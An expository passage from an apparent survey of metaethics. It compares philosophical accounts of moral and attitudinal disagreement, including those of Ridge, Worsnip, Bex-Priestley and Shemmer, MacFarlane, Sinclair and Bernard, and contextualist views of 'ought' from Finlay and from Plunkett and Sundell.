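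The non-hypocrisy clause may not supply the missing explanation. It makes what people advise depend on what they would do in the other person's place, and Bex-Priestley and Shemmer suspected that this brings back Gibbard's problem, that different people can have different plans without disagreeing. Bernard reports their objection, from the article that became Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*. If honest advisers tell others to do only what they themselves would do in the same circumstances, then advising Caesar to stay at home is hardly different from planning to stay at home if one is Caesar. Ridge could give "non-hypocrisy" some other meaning, but Bernard doubts that the account would still give the right result for agent-relative judgements.

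The objection is right about where the advice comes from, but it overlooks that the definition also requires a clash in the person who receives the advice. Brutus and Caesar can each keep their own plan indefinitely, but if both of them advise Caesar, he has to choose between the plans. Caesar never actually faces that choice, since Brutus would never give him honest advice. Ridge still needs to explain why it should make the two men disagree now. Bernard thinks Ridge was on the right track. On Bernard's reading, what matters is that people could use these attitudes to guide one another, whether or not anyone ever does.

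Another reader imagined a man who denies that there were dinosaurs and has built his whole identity around this. A kind and candid adviser might be unwilling to tell him to give up the belief, but she still disagrees with him. Ridge could answer that full candour would require her to say that there were dinosaurs, which on his view already counts as advising the man to believe it. This answer works only if assertion is a form of advice, because her practical advice would be to keep the belief.

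### What someone who says "you may" would advise

At a conference in 2014, the philosopher James Dreier raised an objection that affects many moral disputes. Suppose A thinks a person must do something, and B thinks she may do it or not. They disagree, but only A has any obvious advice to give. Jane and Eric's disagreement about eating meat, described earlier, is an example. Jane thinks eating meat is wrong, so she would advise people against it. Eric thinks it isn't wrong, but he needn't advise anybody to eat meat, and he may even be a vegetarian because he dislikes the taste.

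Ridge anticipated the problem in his book and suggested that B would advise the person to treat not doing the thing as a live option when she deliberates, while A would advise her not to treat it as one. A reader in the online discussion, who reported Dreier's objection, replied that B may not care whether she considers it. Eric can think that a committed vegetarian is permitted to eat meat and also that she need not consider it. He would then give her no advice that conflicts with Jane's.

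In reply, Ridge admitted that the problem deserved more discussion than he had given it, and said he was torn between two answers, though he could accept both. One answer is that B does have advice to give. If someone asked Eric, he would have to say something like "eat it or don't, as you please", while Jane would say "don't eat it". Ridge thought that nobody could coherently adopt a plan not to eat meat together with a plan to eat it or not as she pleases. To use this answer, he would have to extend his definition to cover such inconsistent plans. He also saw that a woman who never feels like eating meat would follow both Jane's advice and Eric's at every meal.

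Ridge's other answer relied on his wider theory of moral judgement. Alwood (2014), reviewing Ridge's *Impassioned Belief*, describes the theory, ecumenical expressivism, as an attempt to combine the advantages of descriptivist realism and expressivist antirealism. Roughly, a person who makes a moral judgement has a commitment about which standards of conduct are acceptable and a belief about what those standards require. Jane and Eric therefore each assert something and recommend a belief to anyone who listens. A listener who accepted both recommendations would have to believe both that acceptable standards forbid eating meat and that they don't, which is a contradiction.

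The second answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the listener feels like eating. But only someone who thinks that moral judgements include beliefs of this kind can give it, which rules out expressivists who take moral judgements to be only attitudes. It also means that in disputes like Jane and Eric's, the conflict appears when someone tries to combine two beliefs, not when she tries to follow two pieces of advice about what to eat.

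Bex-Priestley objects that Ridge's account has a similar difficulty with sentences that combine simpler ones using words such as "if" and "or". Two people may argue about whether, if lying is wrong, getting one's brother to lie is wrong too. Accepting this conditional doesn't amount to saying that lying is wrong, nor does rejecting it amount to saying that lying is all right, and it is hard to find any action that one person would advise and the other would advise against. Ridge could again say that each is asserting something and so recommending a belief. But he would then have to explain what the belief is and why the opposite belief conflicts with it, and expressivists had hoped that an account of disagreement would provide that explanation.

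## What other tests of disagreement have been proposed?

Ridge tests for disagreement by asking what advice people would honestly give. Other philosophers have asked whether one person could hold both people's attitudes at once, whether either person has a reason to change their attitude, or whether both attitudes could be accurate or fulfil their function. A good test should count Brutus and Caesar as disagreeing but not opposing tennis players, and it should also explain disagreement in belief.

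### Two people's attitudes in one mind

On a narrow definition, people disagree only if they believe inconsistent propositions. Worsnip (2019), in *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence*, argues that this leaves out many apparent disagreements, such as those about what to do and those between people with different degrees of confidence. On his wider definition, two people disagree if and only if a single person who combined their attitudes would be incoherent in a way that neither person already is. Without the last condition, someone with incoherent beliefs would count as disagreeing with everyone.

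The test works well for degrees of confidence. If one forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and another gives it 50%, they disagree, because nobody could coherently hold both estimates at once. The test also covers cases where one person's intention conflicts with another's belief. In an example from Shemmer and Bex-Priestley, Becky intends to build a time machine and Kristov believes that time travel is impossible. They disagree, assuming that nobody can coherently intend to do what she believes can't be done.

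The test depends on what incoherence is. In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes, roughly, that attitudes are incoherent when anyone who clearly saw that she held them together would be disposed to give one up. Fink, in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that this account doesn't apply to every combination of attitudes, and that it counts a person as incoherent just for having a single attitude. Bernard thinks the test can survive such objections, because any plausible notion of incoherence should give the right results.

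He sees a more serious problem in arbitrary plans. Two friends are meeting for ice cream. They agree that whoever arrives first will order the same flavour for both, and that any flavour will do. One arbitrarily plans to order vanilla if she arrives first, and the other arbitrarily plans to order chocolate if he does. No one person could coherently hold both plans, "if I'm first, I'll order vanilla" and "if I'm first, I'll order chocolate", so the friends disagree by Worsnip's test. But neither thinks the other has chosen badly, and each will happily eat whatever the other orders.

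Worsnip foresaw this kind of objection. As Shemmer and Bex-Priestley explain his reply, a plan to order vanilla is always a plan for a particular person to order it. The first friend plans for herself to order vanilla, and the second plans for himself to order chocolate. One mind could hold both plans, since they are about different people. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley find this controversial. If Jenny and Serena each plan to leave a party, people would naturally say they have the same plan, but on Worsnip's view Jenny plans for Jenny to leave and Serena plans for Serena to leave.

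The reply also needs an account of what it is to plan for somebody else to do something. If it means intending that the other person do it, the tennis players disagree, because nobody could coherently intend each of them to beat the other. If it means planning what to do if one is that person, as Gibbard thought, the tennis players no longer disagree, but the friends may. The first friend might plan to order vanilla whichever of the two she turns out to be, and the second might plan to order chocolate in either case. They would then have incompatible plans for the same person in the same situation, but they still wouldn't seem to disagree.

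Worsnip could accept that the friends disagree in his wide sense and add that some disagreements don't matter. But he introduced that sense to capture cases that already look like disagreements, and the friends' case doesn't look like one.

### A reason for somebody to change

Shemmer and Bex-Priestley concluded that incoherence is not enough. For two people to disagree, there also has to be something wrong with leaving their attitudes as they are. On the account they first published in 2017, two people disagree if and only if:

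1. they have different attitudes;
2. they share a common project, which sets standards for forming and keeping attitudes; and
3. given those standards, the difference between their attitudes implies that at least one of them has reason to change.

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer designed the account to help expressivists. They thought earlier expressivists had failed to explain disagreement because they offered only descriptive conditions.

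The common project can be something people do together, or just a goal they both have. Suppose Alice believes vaccines cause autism and Bernie believes they don't. Even if they have never met, both aim to believe what is true, so whichever is wrong has reason to change. This holds even if both have reasoned well from their evidence, because the fact that a belief is false is itself a reason against holding it. Similarly, if Andy and Bianca are painting a fence together, but Andy plans to paint it red and Bianca plans to paint it green, their joint project gives at least one of them reason to change plans. If they are instead competing to cover more of the fence in their own colour, their plans are just as incompatible, but they don't disagree.

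The account handles two stories about Buba and Kiki especially well. They live in a community that despises indecision, so when two options seem equally good, they pick one arbitrarily and form a firm intention to act on it. In both stories, Buba picks a film and Kiki picks a restaurant. If they have agreed to spend the evening together, they seem to disagree, and one of them has reason to switch. If they are happy to spend it apart, they don't seem to disagree, and neither has reason to switch. The friends meeting for ice cream don't disagree either, since only one of them will order and any flavour will do.

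In conversation, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested a similar account, in which people disagree in attitude when an objective standard guarantees that at least one of their attitudes is incorrect. But when Buba and Kiki have agreed to spend the evening together, neither the film nor the restaurant is the wrong choice. Railton might say that they were wrong to choose separately. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley answer that if Buba and Kiki had both picked the film separately, they would have made the same mistake and agreed completely.

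They tested whether other people shared their intuitions by asking 200 people about the version in which Buba and Kiki have agreed to spend the evening together. They excluded anyone who had misunderstood the story, for instance by assuming that Buba and Kiki had each come to think their own choice was better. Of the rest, 80% said that the two disagree. *It's common sense* (Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer 2025) reports two preregistered studies of a case in which people's intentions clash but their beliefs don't, and concludes that ordinary intuitions count against the view that only beliefs can disagree.

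These results support Stevenson's claim that people can disagree without having conflicting beliefs. They are weaker evidence about the state of disagreement, because in the survey story Buba and Kiki each announce what they are willing to do, and some respondents may have been thinking of the argument the two were about to have.

### What a normative account gives up

On this account, knowing two people's states of mind isn't enough to tell whether they disagree. Someone who knew exactly what Buba and Kiki intended would still have to judge what they had reason to do. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley accept that the same states of mind may amount to a disagreement in one setting and not in another, and they count this as an advantage. But accepting this means giving up MacFarlane's principle that disagreement depends only on people's attitudes to the matter itself.

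Worsnip also holds that whether two people disagree depends on a normative question, namely whether their attitudes are jointly incoherent. But his account requires less, because he thinks coherence can play this role even if no one has a reason to be coherent.

If disagreement depends on reasons, people with different views about reasons may also differ about who disagrees. For example, Amelia prefers vanilla ice cream and Brooke prefers chocolate. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley think Amelia and Brooke don't disagree, because neither has reason to change. A gourmet who thinks everyone ought to cultivate good taste might say they do. To decide who is right, one would have to ask what projects Amelia and Brooke share and whether those require the same tastes. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley accept that whether people can disagree about taste at all is therefore a normative question.

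This also affects Moore's argument, which started from the supposedly plain fact that people differ in opinion about right and wrong. If saying that two people disagree means that one of them has reason to change, then no one could establish by observation that they disagree. Philosophers who differ about what reasons people have may therefore be unable to use moral disagreement as neutral evidence for or against a theory of ethics.

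The ancient Greeks and Indians are a difficult case for the account. Anyone who has beliefs plausibly aims at truth, but what project everyone shares just by being for or against something is less obvious. Bernard points out that Bex-Priestley and Shemmer leave each expressivist to say what that project is. Someone might propose that everybody who makes moral judgements is trying to work out rules that people can live by together. That would give the Greeks and Indians something to disagree about, but the proposal would need its own defence, and an amoralist might not share the project.

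### Accuracy from any standpoint

MacFarlane holds that a judgement can be accurate when assessed from one standpoint and inaccurate when assessed from another. On his account, people can disagree about matters such as taste without a common project, even if no standard of taste applies to everyone. In Ridge's wording, quoted in the discussion of *Chapter 6*, two people disagree if and only if, from any standpoint of assessment, the accuracy of one person's attitude rules out the accuracy of the other's.

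Suppose one person judges that mushrooms are delicious and another judges that they aren't. By a mushroom lover's standards only the first judgement is accurate, and by a mushroom hater's standards only the second is. The two judgements are never both accurate from the same standpoint, so the people disagree. If they had said only "I like mushrooms" and "I don't", both could have been accurate from every standpoint. MacFarlane can therefore keep Moore's contrast between moral disputes and remarks about liking sugar without assuming moral facts independent of anyone's standpoint.

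The account also handles Jane and Eric's dispute about eating meat, which was difficult for Ridge's own condition because Eric may have no advice to give. If the standpoints are moral perspectives, as Ridge suggested, then "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat isn't wrong" can't both be accurate from the same perspective. Ridge thought this condition could usefully supplement his own, but he had reservations about relying on it alone.

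Disagreements over plans are harder to explain this way. Buba's intention to see a film is neither accurate nor inaccurate, so this condition does not explain why he disagrees with Kiki when they have agreed to spend the evening together.

Dreier raised a further difficulty for expressivists. He granted that the account may give the right results, but objected that it doesn't explain what about two people's states of mind makes them disagree. The account would imply that Jane's and Eric's judgements are never accurate together, but an expressivist would still have to explain why attitudes like theirs can't be.

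### What states of mind are for

Sinclair (2021) tries to provide such an explanation by appealing to the functions of mental states. His book *Practical Expressivism* emphasises the use of moral judgements to coordinate what people do. He wanted a single account of disagreement because he thought ordinary people see no difference, as disagreement, between moral disagreement and other kinds. On his definition, quoted by Bernard, two people disagree in thought if and only if they have mental states that "cannot collectively fulfil their constitutive functions".

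A mental state's constitutive function is what states of its kind are for. According to Sinclair, beliefs are for representing things accurately, and attitudes are for bringing about what they favour. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be accurate. Likewise, if one person requires something and another forbids it, only one of them can get the result their attitude is for. Köhler (2022), reviewing Sinclair's book *Practical Expressivism* under the same title, says that Sinclair shows how much functions can help expressivists.

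The definition explains well why people who suppose opposite things don't disagree. Two mathematicians can make opposite suppositions and both succeed, because a supposition succeeds if it is useful in a proof. Worsnip's test gives a less clear answer here, because it depends on whether one person could coherently suppose both things at once.

Sinclair also thought his definition could explain why someone who believes a claim disagrees with someone who suspends judgement about it. To do that, he has to say what suspending judgement is for. If one juror suspends judgement to avoid believing something on weak evidence, she can succeed even when a second juror's belief that the defendant is guilty is accurate. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer can give a simpler explanation. If the defendant is guilty, the first juror has reason to believe it, and if he is innocent, the second has reason to stop believing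 he is guilty.

Köhler objects, according to Bernard, that by Sinclair's definition two people disagree when one believes something and the other merely wishes it were false. Suppose a forecaster believes that it will rain on Saturday, and a bride marrying that day wants it to stay dry. The belief fulfills its function only if it rains, and the desire only if it doesn't. The two therefore disagree by Sinclair's definition, although the bride may fully accept the forecast. If she does, the definition implies that she disagrees with herself, as does anyone who expects something unwelcome.

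In *Moral Disagreement and Reason-Giving*, Sinclair says moral attitudes have a more specific function, which is to advocate and reinforce collective patterns of action and reaction. This might explain why Jane doesn't disagree with a sociologist who correctly believes that most people will keep eating meat, since she can go on advocating vegetarianism anyway. But if advocating were enough for an attitude to succeed, two people with opposed moral attitudes could both succeed, and their attitudes wouldn't conflict. If Jane's attitude succeeds only when people actually stop eating meat, it conflicts with her opponents' attitudes, but also with the sociologist's belief.

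### Deciding on someone else's behalf

Bernard keeps Sinclair's general definition but gives normative judgements a different function, which is to bring about intentions. He takes this from the philosopher Alisabeth Ayars, who holds that to judge that someone should do something is to make a decision on that person's behalf. A decision in this sense settles what to do in the light of reasons, and it fulfils its function when the person forms the intention. Bernard holds that two such judgements about a person disagree when they necessarily can't both fulfil their function without giving that person inconsistent intentions.

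Bernard's main motive is to explain agent-relative judgements. If judging that Caesar should stay at home meant favouring his staying there, Brutus's judgement would conflict with his own desire that Caesar go to the Senate, and Brutus would disagree with himself. On Bernard's account, Brutus has made a decision for Caesar based on Caesar's interests, and he can consistently want Caesar to do the opposite. Brutus still disagrees with Caesar, because Caesar can't consistently intend both to go and to stay at home.

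Unlike Ayars, Bernard allows that two judgements may be compatible even if nobody could act on both. He uses an example from the philosopher Margaret Shea. Bob has promised to visit his great-aunt in a nursing home, which allows only one visitor per weekend. He has booked a luxury trip instead, and his sister Ann knows it. It seems coherent to think that Bob should visit and that, since he won't, Ann should. For Ayars the two judgements are incoherent, because Bob and Ann can't both go. Bernard counts them as compatible because Bob and Ann can each form the intention to visit.

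The account also avoids the objection about the bride. A runner may decide that she should win a race while a spectator believes that she won't. Her decision can still produce an intention to win, so it doesn't conflict with the spectator's belief. The friends meeting for ice cream don't disagree either, because they picked their flavours arbitrarily, and Ayars doesn't count a pick as a decision unless reasons settled it.

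For the same reason, Bernard has trouble explaining the case where Buba and Kiki have agreed to spend the evening together. They also picked arbitrarily, yet most people say they disagree. Bernard does discuss decisions that people make for a group. If two people have agreed to share a taxi, but one decides on an Uber and the other on a black cab, their decisions can't both produce the joint intention they need. He could extend this to arbitrary intentions by saying that people disagree when their intentions have to fit into a joint plan but can't. But a joint plan is much like the common project that Bex-Priestley and Shemmer require.

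### Where the accounts conflict

The table shows whether people disagree according to each account. The second column gives the answer that most of these philosophers would expect.

| Case | Expected | Worsnip | Bex-Priestley and Shemmer | MacFarlane | Sinclair | Bernard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who never meet: the Greeks and Indians | Yes | Yes | Only if they share a project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
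| Rivals in a game who both want to win | No | Depends on what it is to plan for someone else | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent-relative judgements: Brutus and Caesar | Yes | Yes | Only if they share a project | Yes | Yes, but Brutus also disagrees with himself | Yes |
| Arbitrary plans: the ice cream | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Belief against suspended judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not obviously, since suspending judgement is neither accurate nor inaccurate | Depends on what suspending judgement is for | Depends on what suspending judgement is for |
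| Opposite suppositions | No | Unclear | No, unless they are working on something together | No | No | No |

An account that makes disagreement depend only on people's attitudes easily covers disagreement between strangers, but it can't allow the same attitudes to disagree in one setting and not in another. The two stories about Buba and Kiki seem to require this. A defender of the account could reply that the attitudes differ. When the two have agreed to spend the evening together, Buba may intend that *they* see a film, whereas otherwise he intends only to see one himself. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley describe his state of mind as the same in both stories. Treating it as different seems at least as natural, and would remove one of their reasons for making disagreement depend on the setting.

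Expressivists also struggle to explain both disagreement and agent-relative judgements. Carlos Núñez argues that they can't explain both if they treat normative judgements as states that, like desires, aim to change the world. If Brutus's judgement is a plan for being in Caesar's place, expressivists face Ridge's objection to Gibbard. If it is a desire about what Caesar does, Brutus disagrees with himself. Bernard hopes to avoid this choice by treating the judgement as a decision for Caesar. This is an odd sort of decision, because Brutus will never tell Caesar about it, so it can't produce the intention it is meant to produce.

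A single account of disagreement in belief and in attitude can also count too much as disagreement. The more general the feature it relies on, the more likely it is to include pairs of states that don't disagree, as when Sinclair's definition made the bride disagree with the forecaster. Bernard avoids that result by giving normative judgements a narrower function, but this makes it harder to explain disputes in which one side only thinks something is permitted. Ayars describes one person who thinks Aisha should climb Kilimanjaro and another who thinks it is not the case that she should. Bernard treats the second person as having decided that Aisha *shouldn't* climb. But someone who thinks she may do as she likes has no particular intention for her, so it is unclear what the first person's decision conflicts with.

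MacFarlane's condition can account for disagreement about permission, but it relies on the accuracy of moral judgements, which expressivists still have to explain. Eriksson argues in *Disagreement and inconsistency* (2022) that even if expressivists had a satisfactory account of disagreement, it would not explain why some moral sentences are inconsistent with each other, because inconsistent sentences need not express states of mind that disagree.

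## Can people disagree if they use "ought" with different meanings?

Stevenson used opposed attitudes to explain how people can disagree when their statements don't contradict each other. Suppose one person wants a new road built and another wants it stopped. They disagree in attitude whether "good" expresses their desires or only reports them. Subjectivists, whom Stevenson was arguing against, can therefore accept his account of disagreement and still reject his account of what moral words mean.

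Contextualists can say that people who use "ought" with different meanings still disagree in attitude. People who accept a moral standard usually want others to follow it, so two speakers who each describe what their own standard requires may both speak truly and still want opposite things.

James Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, argued that expressivists explain disagreement no better than contextualists, who think "wrong" works like "I" or "here" and picks out different properties for speakers with different moral outlooks. Expressivists can describe the contents of opposed moral judgements so that nobody could coherently accept both, as Gibbard did using sets of detailed plans. Dreier thought this was not enough. In an example he took from Andy Egan, someone in Canberra thinks "Sydney is nearby" while someone in Boston thinks "Sydney is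 not nearby". Nobody could coherently accept both thoughts in the same place, yet the two don't disagree. Expressivists still have to explain why two people's plans conflict rather than merely differ. If the attitudes themselves explain it, contextualists can use the same explanation, since the speakers they describe may have the same attitudes.

### Lost disagreement

In *Disagreement Lost and Found* (2017), Stephen Finlay calls the contextualist's problem "lost disagreement". Immanuel, whose views resemble Kant's, says that one ought to tell the truth even to axe-wielding murderers, meaning that this is necessary for acting on a principle that everyone could adopt. Jeremy, whose views resemble Bentham's, says that one ought not to tell them the truth, meaning that withholding it is necessary to maximise happiness. Both claims could be true, so neither man has denied what the other said,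 yet nearly everyone would say that they disagree.

This is Moore's objection to subjectivism, applied to a theory that need not mention anyone's feelings. Dreier illustrates the problem with a phone call to his wife. He asks where her tax form is, and she says she is sure it's not here. "Okay," he answers, "it must be here." She denies that the form is "here" and he asserts it, but they agree about where the form is. If "ought" shifts its meaning between speakers as "here" does, a contextualist has to explain why Immanuel and Jeremy disagree when Dreier and his wife do not.

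Contextualists have proposed many explanations of how such people can disagree. Most appeal to attitudes that speakers convey without stating. In some, the attitudes are about the action, such as telling the murderer the truth. In others, they are about how to use the word "ought".

### Ten miners and an adviser

Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, began with people who want the same thing but have different information. They took their main example from MacFarlane and Niko Kolodny. A flood has trapped ten miners together in shaft A or shaft B. Agent, who must decide what to do, can block one shaft with sandbags but not both, and thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either. If he blocks the shaft they are in, all ten will live, and if he blocks the other, all ten will drown. If he blocks neither, both shafts will partly flood and only the miner deepest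 down will drown.

Agent has an adviser who knows more about the shafts, but not where the miners are. The adviser's evidence suggests that an attempt to block A will fail and both shafts will partially flood, so nine miners will survive whichever shaft they are in. Leaving both shafts open will save all ten if they are in A and drown all ten if they are in B. The expected number of survivors therefore depends on whose information we use.

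| Option | Given Agent's information | Given the adviser's information |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| Block B | (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 10) = 5 | (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 10) = 5 |
| Block neither | 1 × 9 = 9 | (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 |

The agent concludes that he ought to block neither shaft, and the adviser tells him that he ought to block A. Each has picked the best option given his own information, so a contextualist can count both claims as true. Neither can mean what would be best given all the facts, because each knows that some other option would save all ten miners, though not which one.

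Kolodny and MacFarlane objected that this makes advice pointless. If Agent was asking what he ought to do given his own information, he already had the right answer, and the adviser answered a different question. A contextualist might reply that people in a conversation use "ought" relative to everything they know between them. Agent's claim would then be false, and the adviser would be contradicting it.

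But help can also come from outside the conversation. Suppose a physicist arrives by helicopter and says that the miners are definitely in shaft A. Björnsson and Finlay considered a version of contextualism on which Agent was asking what he ought to do given the best information he would have by the time he had to act. His claim would then be false once the physicist spoke, even though he had reasoned well. Oddly, it would have been true if she had not helped him.

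Björnsson and Finlay used figures to make the point clearer. Suppose the physicist's evidence is complicated, so that Agent has a 99% chance of understanding it and saving all ten miners, and a 1% chance of misreading it, blocking neither shaft and saving nine. Without her evidence, he is certain to work out what he ought to do given what he knows, and will save nine. By speaking, she makes him slightly less likely to answer his question correctly, but she obviously should speak.

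They concluded that Agent doesn't fundamentally care which sentences containing "ought" are true. He wants to save the miners, and he wants to act on the best information because it would help him save them. The adviser also wants to save them but recommends a different action. Their claims about what Agent ought to do may be compatible, but he can't act on both.

MacFarlane held instead that Agent and the adviser are discussing a single claim, which is true from Agent's standpoint and false from the adviser's. Björnsson and Finlay answered that this leaves the same puzzle, because if Agent only wants to know what is true from his own standpoint, learning what is true from someone else's won't help him. They concluded that MacFarlane also has to appeal to what the two are trying to achieve, so his theory has no advantage here.

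### Disagreement in one direction

The miners' case is an unusual conflict because Agent will gladly change his mind when he learns that the adviser knows more. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, thought this made the disagreement one-sided.

In his example, a kidnapper forces Angie to choose one of two six-chambered revolvers, aim it at her own head and fire once. Angie knows that the left revolver was loaded with one round and the right with three, so she concludes that she ought to use the left. Bertie, a fellow captive, knows that five people have already fired the left revolver and survived. Nobody has spun its cylinder between shots, so the next shot will be fatal. He tells Angie that she ought to use the right one.

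Finlay thought that Bertie disagrees with Angie but that she doesn't disagree with him. She preferred the left revolver only in the absence of better information, so her preference yields to his, but not the reverse. Finlay called a preference's resistance to yielding "robustness" and made it a condition of disagreement. Contradiction is symmetric, so if the two disagreed because their beliefs contradicted each other, Angie would disagree with Bertie too.

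This is some evidence for Finlay's account, but some people won't share the intuition. Before Bertie spoke, Angie would have rejected the claim that she ought to use the right revolver, so they might say that she disagreed with him then and later gave in.

What a detective could say after the event is stronger evidence that "ought" is sensitive to information. Suppose Angie uses the left revolver and survives with a serious injury. Connie, a detective who has learned everything Bertie knew, could tell her, "You were right. You ought to have used the left one", meaning it was the only sensible choice given what Angie knew. She could also say, "It turns out you were mistaken. You ought to have used the right one." Both remarks seem appropriate, though Connie knows the same facts in each case.

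### From information to standards

Moral opponents like Immanuel and Jeremy may know all the same facts but not share a goal. Björnsson and Finlay used the example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave. Modern readers say he ought not to. If Huck means that his society's standard requires it, he may be right, and the readers may be right by their own standard. They are still in conflict with him over what to do in a situation like his.

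Finlay calls this account quasi-expressivism. For Immanuel and Jeremy, it works as follows.

1. Immanuel believes that his standard requires telling the murderer the truth.
2. He subscribes to that standard, which normally involves wanting people to follow it.
3. So he favours telling the murderer the truth.
4. By similar steps, Jeremy opposes it.
5. Their beliefs can both be true, but their attitudes to telling the truth can't both be satisfied.

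Listeners can tell what either man favours, because people who say "ought" without qualification usually care about the standard they have in mind. Expressivists think the speaker's attitude is part of what the word means. Quasi-expressivists think speakers convey it by using the word, much as someone who says "it's cold in here" may convey that she wants the window closed. A historian can say that Huck "knew that he ought to tell on Jim" to describe the code Huck was taught, without conveying support for it.

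In his 2014 paper, Finlay gave a more specific theory of what the word means. Roughly, to say that someone ought to do something is to say that doing it would make some goal more likely than anything else the person could do would. The speaker usually leaves the goal unstated. Suppose Frank is felling a tree towards his neighbour's house to avenge his poisoned dog. Dora tells him he ought to stop, meaning for the safety of the house, and he answers that he ought to go on, meaning for revenge. Each is right about what would serve the goal they have in mind, but they want opposite things. Since neither prefers the other's goal, each disagrees in attitude with the other.

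Finlay's theory also helps with a problem that expressivists have about permission. In Dreier's example, Judith might think that you ought to write an invitation by hand, that you ought not to, or that you may do either, or she might have no view at all. Expressivists can treat the first two judgements as plans for and against writing by hand, but they struggle to distinguish thinking it optional from being undecided, because she has no plan in either case. Finlay can distinguish them by her beliefs. If she thinks handwriting is optional, she has no preference because she believes that the relevant goal or standard doesn't call for it. If she is undecided, she doesn't have that belief.

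Finlay can use this to explain the disagreement between Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who thinks it isn't. If they have different standards, Jane opposes eating meat and Eric's standard gives him no reason to oppose it. Nobody could both oppose it and not oppose it. This conflict is weak, but Stevenson allowed for something like it when he wrote that one person's attitude need only be "less favourable" than the other's.

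### Wanting what one thinks wrong

Quasi-expressivism has more trouble with people who hope others will do what they ought not to do. Björnsson and Finlay credit Ridge with pointing out that someone can subscribe to a moral standard and still hope a political opponent violates it. Brutus similarly thinks Caesar ought to stay at home but wants him to go to the Senate.

Finlay's 2014 paper suggests how to treat the case of Brutus. Suppose Sadie gloats after Angie's injury, "You were wrong. You ought to have used the right one." Finlay said that Sadie conveys a hypothetical preference for the right revolver, one she would have had if she had wanted Angie to survive unharmed. She doesn't actually have it, because she wanted Angie to be hurt. Likewise, Brutus would prefer that Caesar stay at home if he wanted Caesar to live. On this account, Brutus disagrees with Caesar about how to serve Caesar's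 interests, and neither has to plan for being the other. The account also implies, less plausibly, that Caesar doesn't disagree with Brutus, who knows about the plot.

The solution works because Brutus and Caesar are both considering the same goal, Caesar's interests. The two mothers whose sons are competing for a school place may not share a goal. The first thinks the second ought to help the second's own son, and the second thinks she ought to withdraw him. If they have the same moral standard, they have contradictory beliefs about what it requires. But if the first believes in family loyalty and the second in strict impartiality, their claims may both be true. Both mothers also want the second's son withdrawn, so their actual preferences don't clash, although Finlay held that disagreements between people with different basic goals always involve such a clash.

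He could say that the first mother's moral attitude favours helping the boy, even though her overall preference doesn't. That seems right, but he would then need a way to distinguish her moral attitude from the other things she wants, a difficulty Stevenson also had.

### A dispute about the word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, offered contextualists a different explanation. They were answering a common argument in metaethics that if two people disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. R. M. HareTML applied this argument in 1952 to a missionary and cannibals who call very different people "good".

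Plunkett and Sundell began with an example to show that people can disagree without literally contradicting each other. One person says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another replies, "No, there are two." On a common view of number words, "there is one" literally means that there is at least one, so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one.

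People may also convey views about how to use a word. Oscar and Callie are cooking chili together and have both tasted it. He says it's spicy, and she says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes. According to Plunkett and Sundell, they are negotiating how hot food has to be to count as "spicy". This matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls the dish spicy. Similarly, callers to a sports radio programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. They all knew how fast he had run, but they disagreed over whether to apply the word "athlete" to a horse.

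Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. It can have serious consequences. Suppose one official defines torture as the United Nations does, as inflicting severe suffering to punish someone or get information. Another uses a definition the US Justice Department once used, which covers only pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a major bodily function. The first can truly say that waterboarding is torture, and the second can truly say that it isn't. They still disagree about which definition to use in deciding how to treat prisoners.

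On Plunkett and Sundell's view, Immanuel and Jeremy each describe their own standard correctly while urging people to use "ought" for what that standard requires. Both men may care a great deal about what "ought" means, because people use the word to decide how to live. Plunkett and Sundell saw a forerunner of their view in Stevenson's 1938 article "Persuasive Definitions", which discusses how people press one another to change what a word of praise or blame describes. Quasi-expressivists and their metalinguistic rivals have therefore developed different parts of Stevenson's work.

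### Finlay's objections and the best reply

Finlay agreed that people often argue about how to use moral words, but he didn't think this was the disagreement contextualists had failed to explain. Immanuel and Jeremy seem to disagree about what to do when a murderer asks a question, not about how to talk about it.

The metalinguistic view also has difficulty explaining disagreement between people in separate conversations. Suppose Jeremy states his view to John while Immanuel states his to Gottfried. Jeremy and Immanuel disagree, even if neither has an opinion about how the other should talk. Jeremy might even want Immanuel to keep telling Gottfried that he ought to be truthful, because Jeremy believes that Gottfried perversely does whatever he thinks he ought not to do.

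People can also disagree about what someone should say while agreeing on the moral question. Two voters might both reject a politician's claim that undocumented immigrants ought to be deported. One hopes he keeps making it, because it drives away reasonable supporters. The other wants him to stop, because it stirs up racial tension.

Plunkett and Sundell have a good reply to the objection about separate conversations. They treat disagreement as a state that people can be in without ever talking, but only if they accept things that make incompatible demands. They say, for example, that David Lewis and Hegel disagree about philosophical method. Immanuel and Jeremy might each have a general view about which concept "ought" should express when people are deciding how to live. Jeremy's hope about Gottfried would then be an exception he makes for an odd listener, just as someone who values honesty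 may approve of an occasional lie.

They can also explain why the dispute seems to be about the murderer, by distinguishing what people are arguing about from why they are arguing. A couple may argue about the merits of Subarus because they have to choose a car together, but their argument is still about Subarus. Likewise, Immanuel and Jeremy might argue about a word because they differ over what to do.

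This reply works well for "torture" and "athlete", but contextualists who use it for "ought" concede too much. If the two men argue about the word because they already differ over telling the murderer the truth, they disagree before either has thought about the word. Critics accused contextualists of failing to explain that earlier disagreement.

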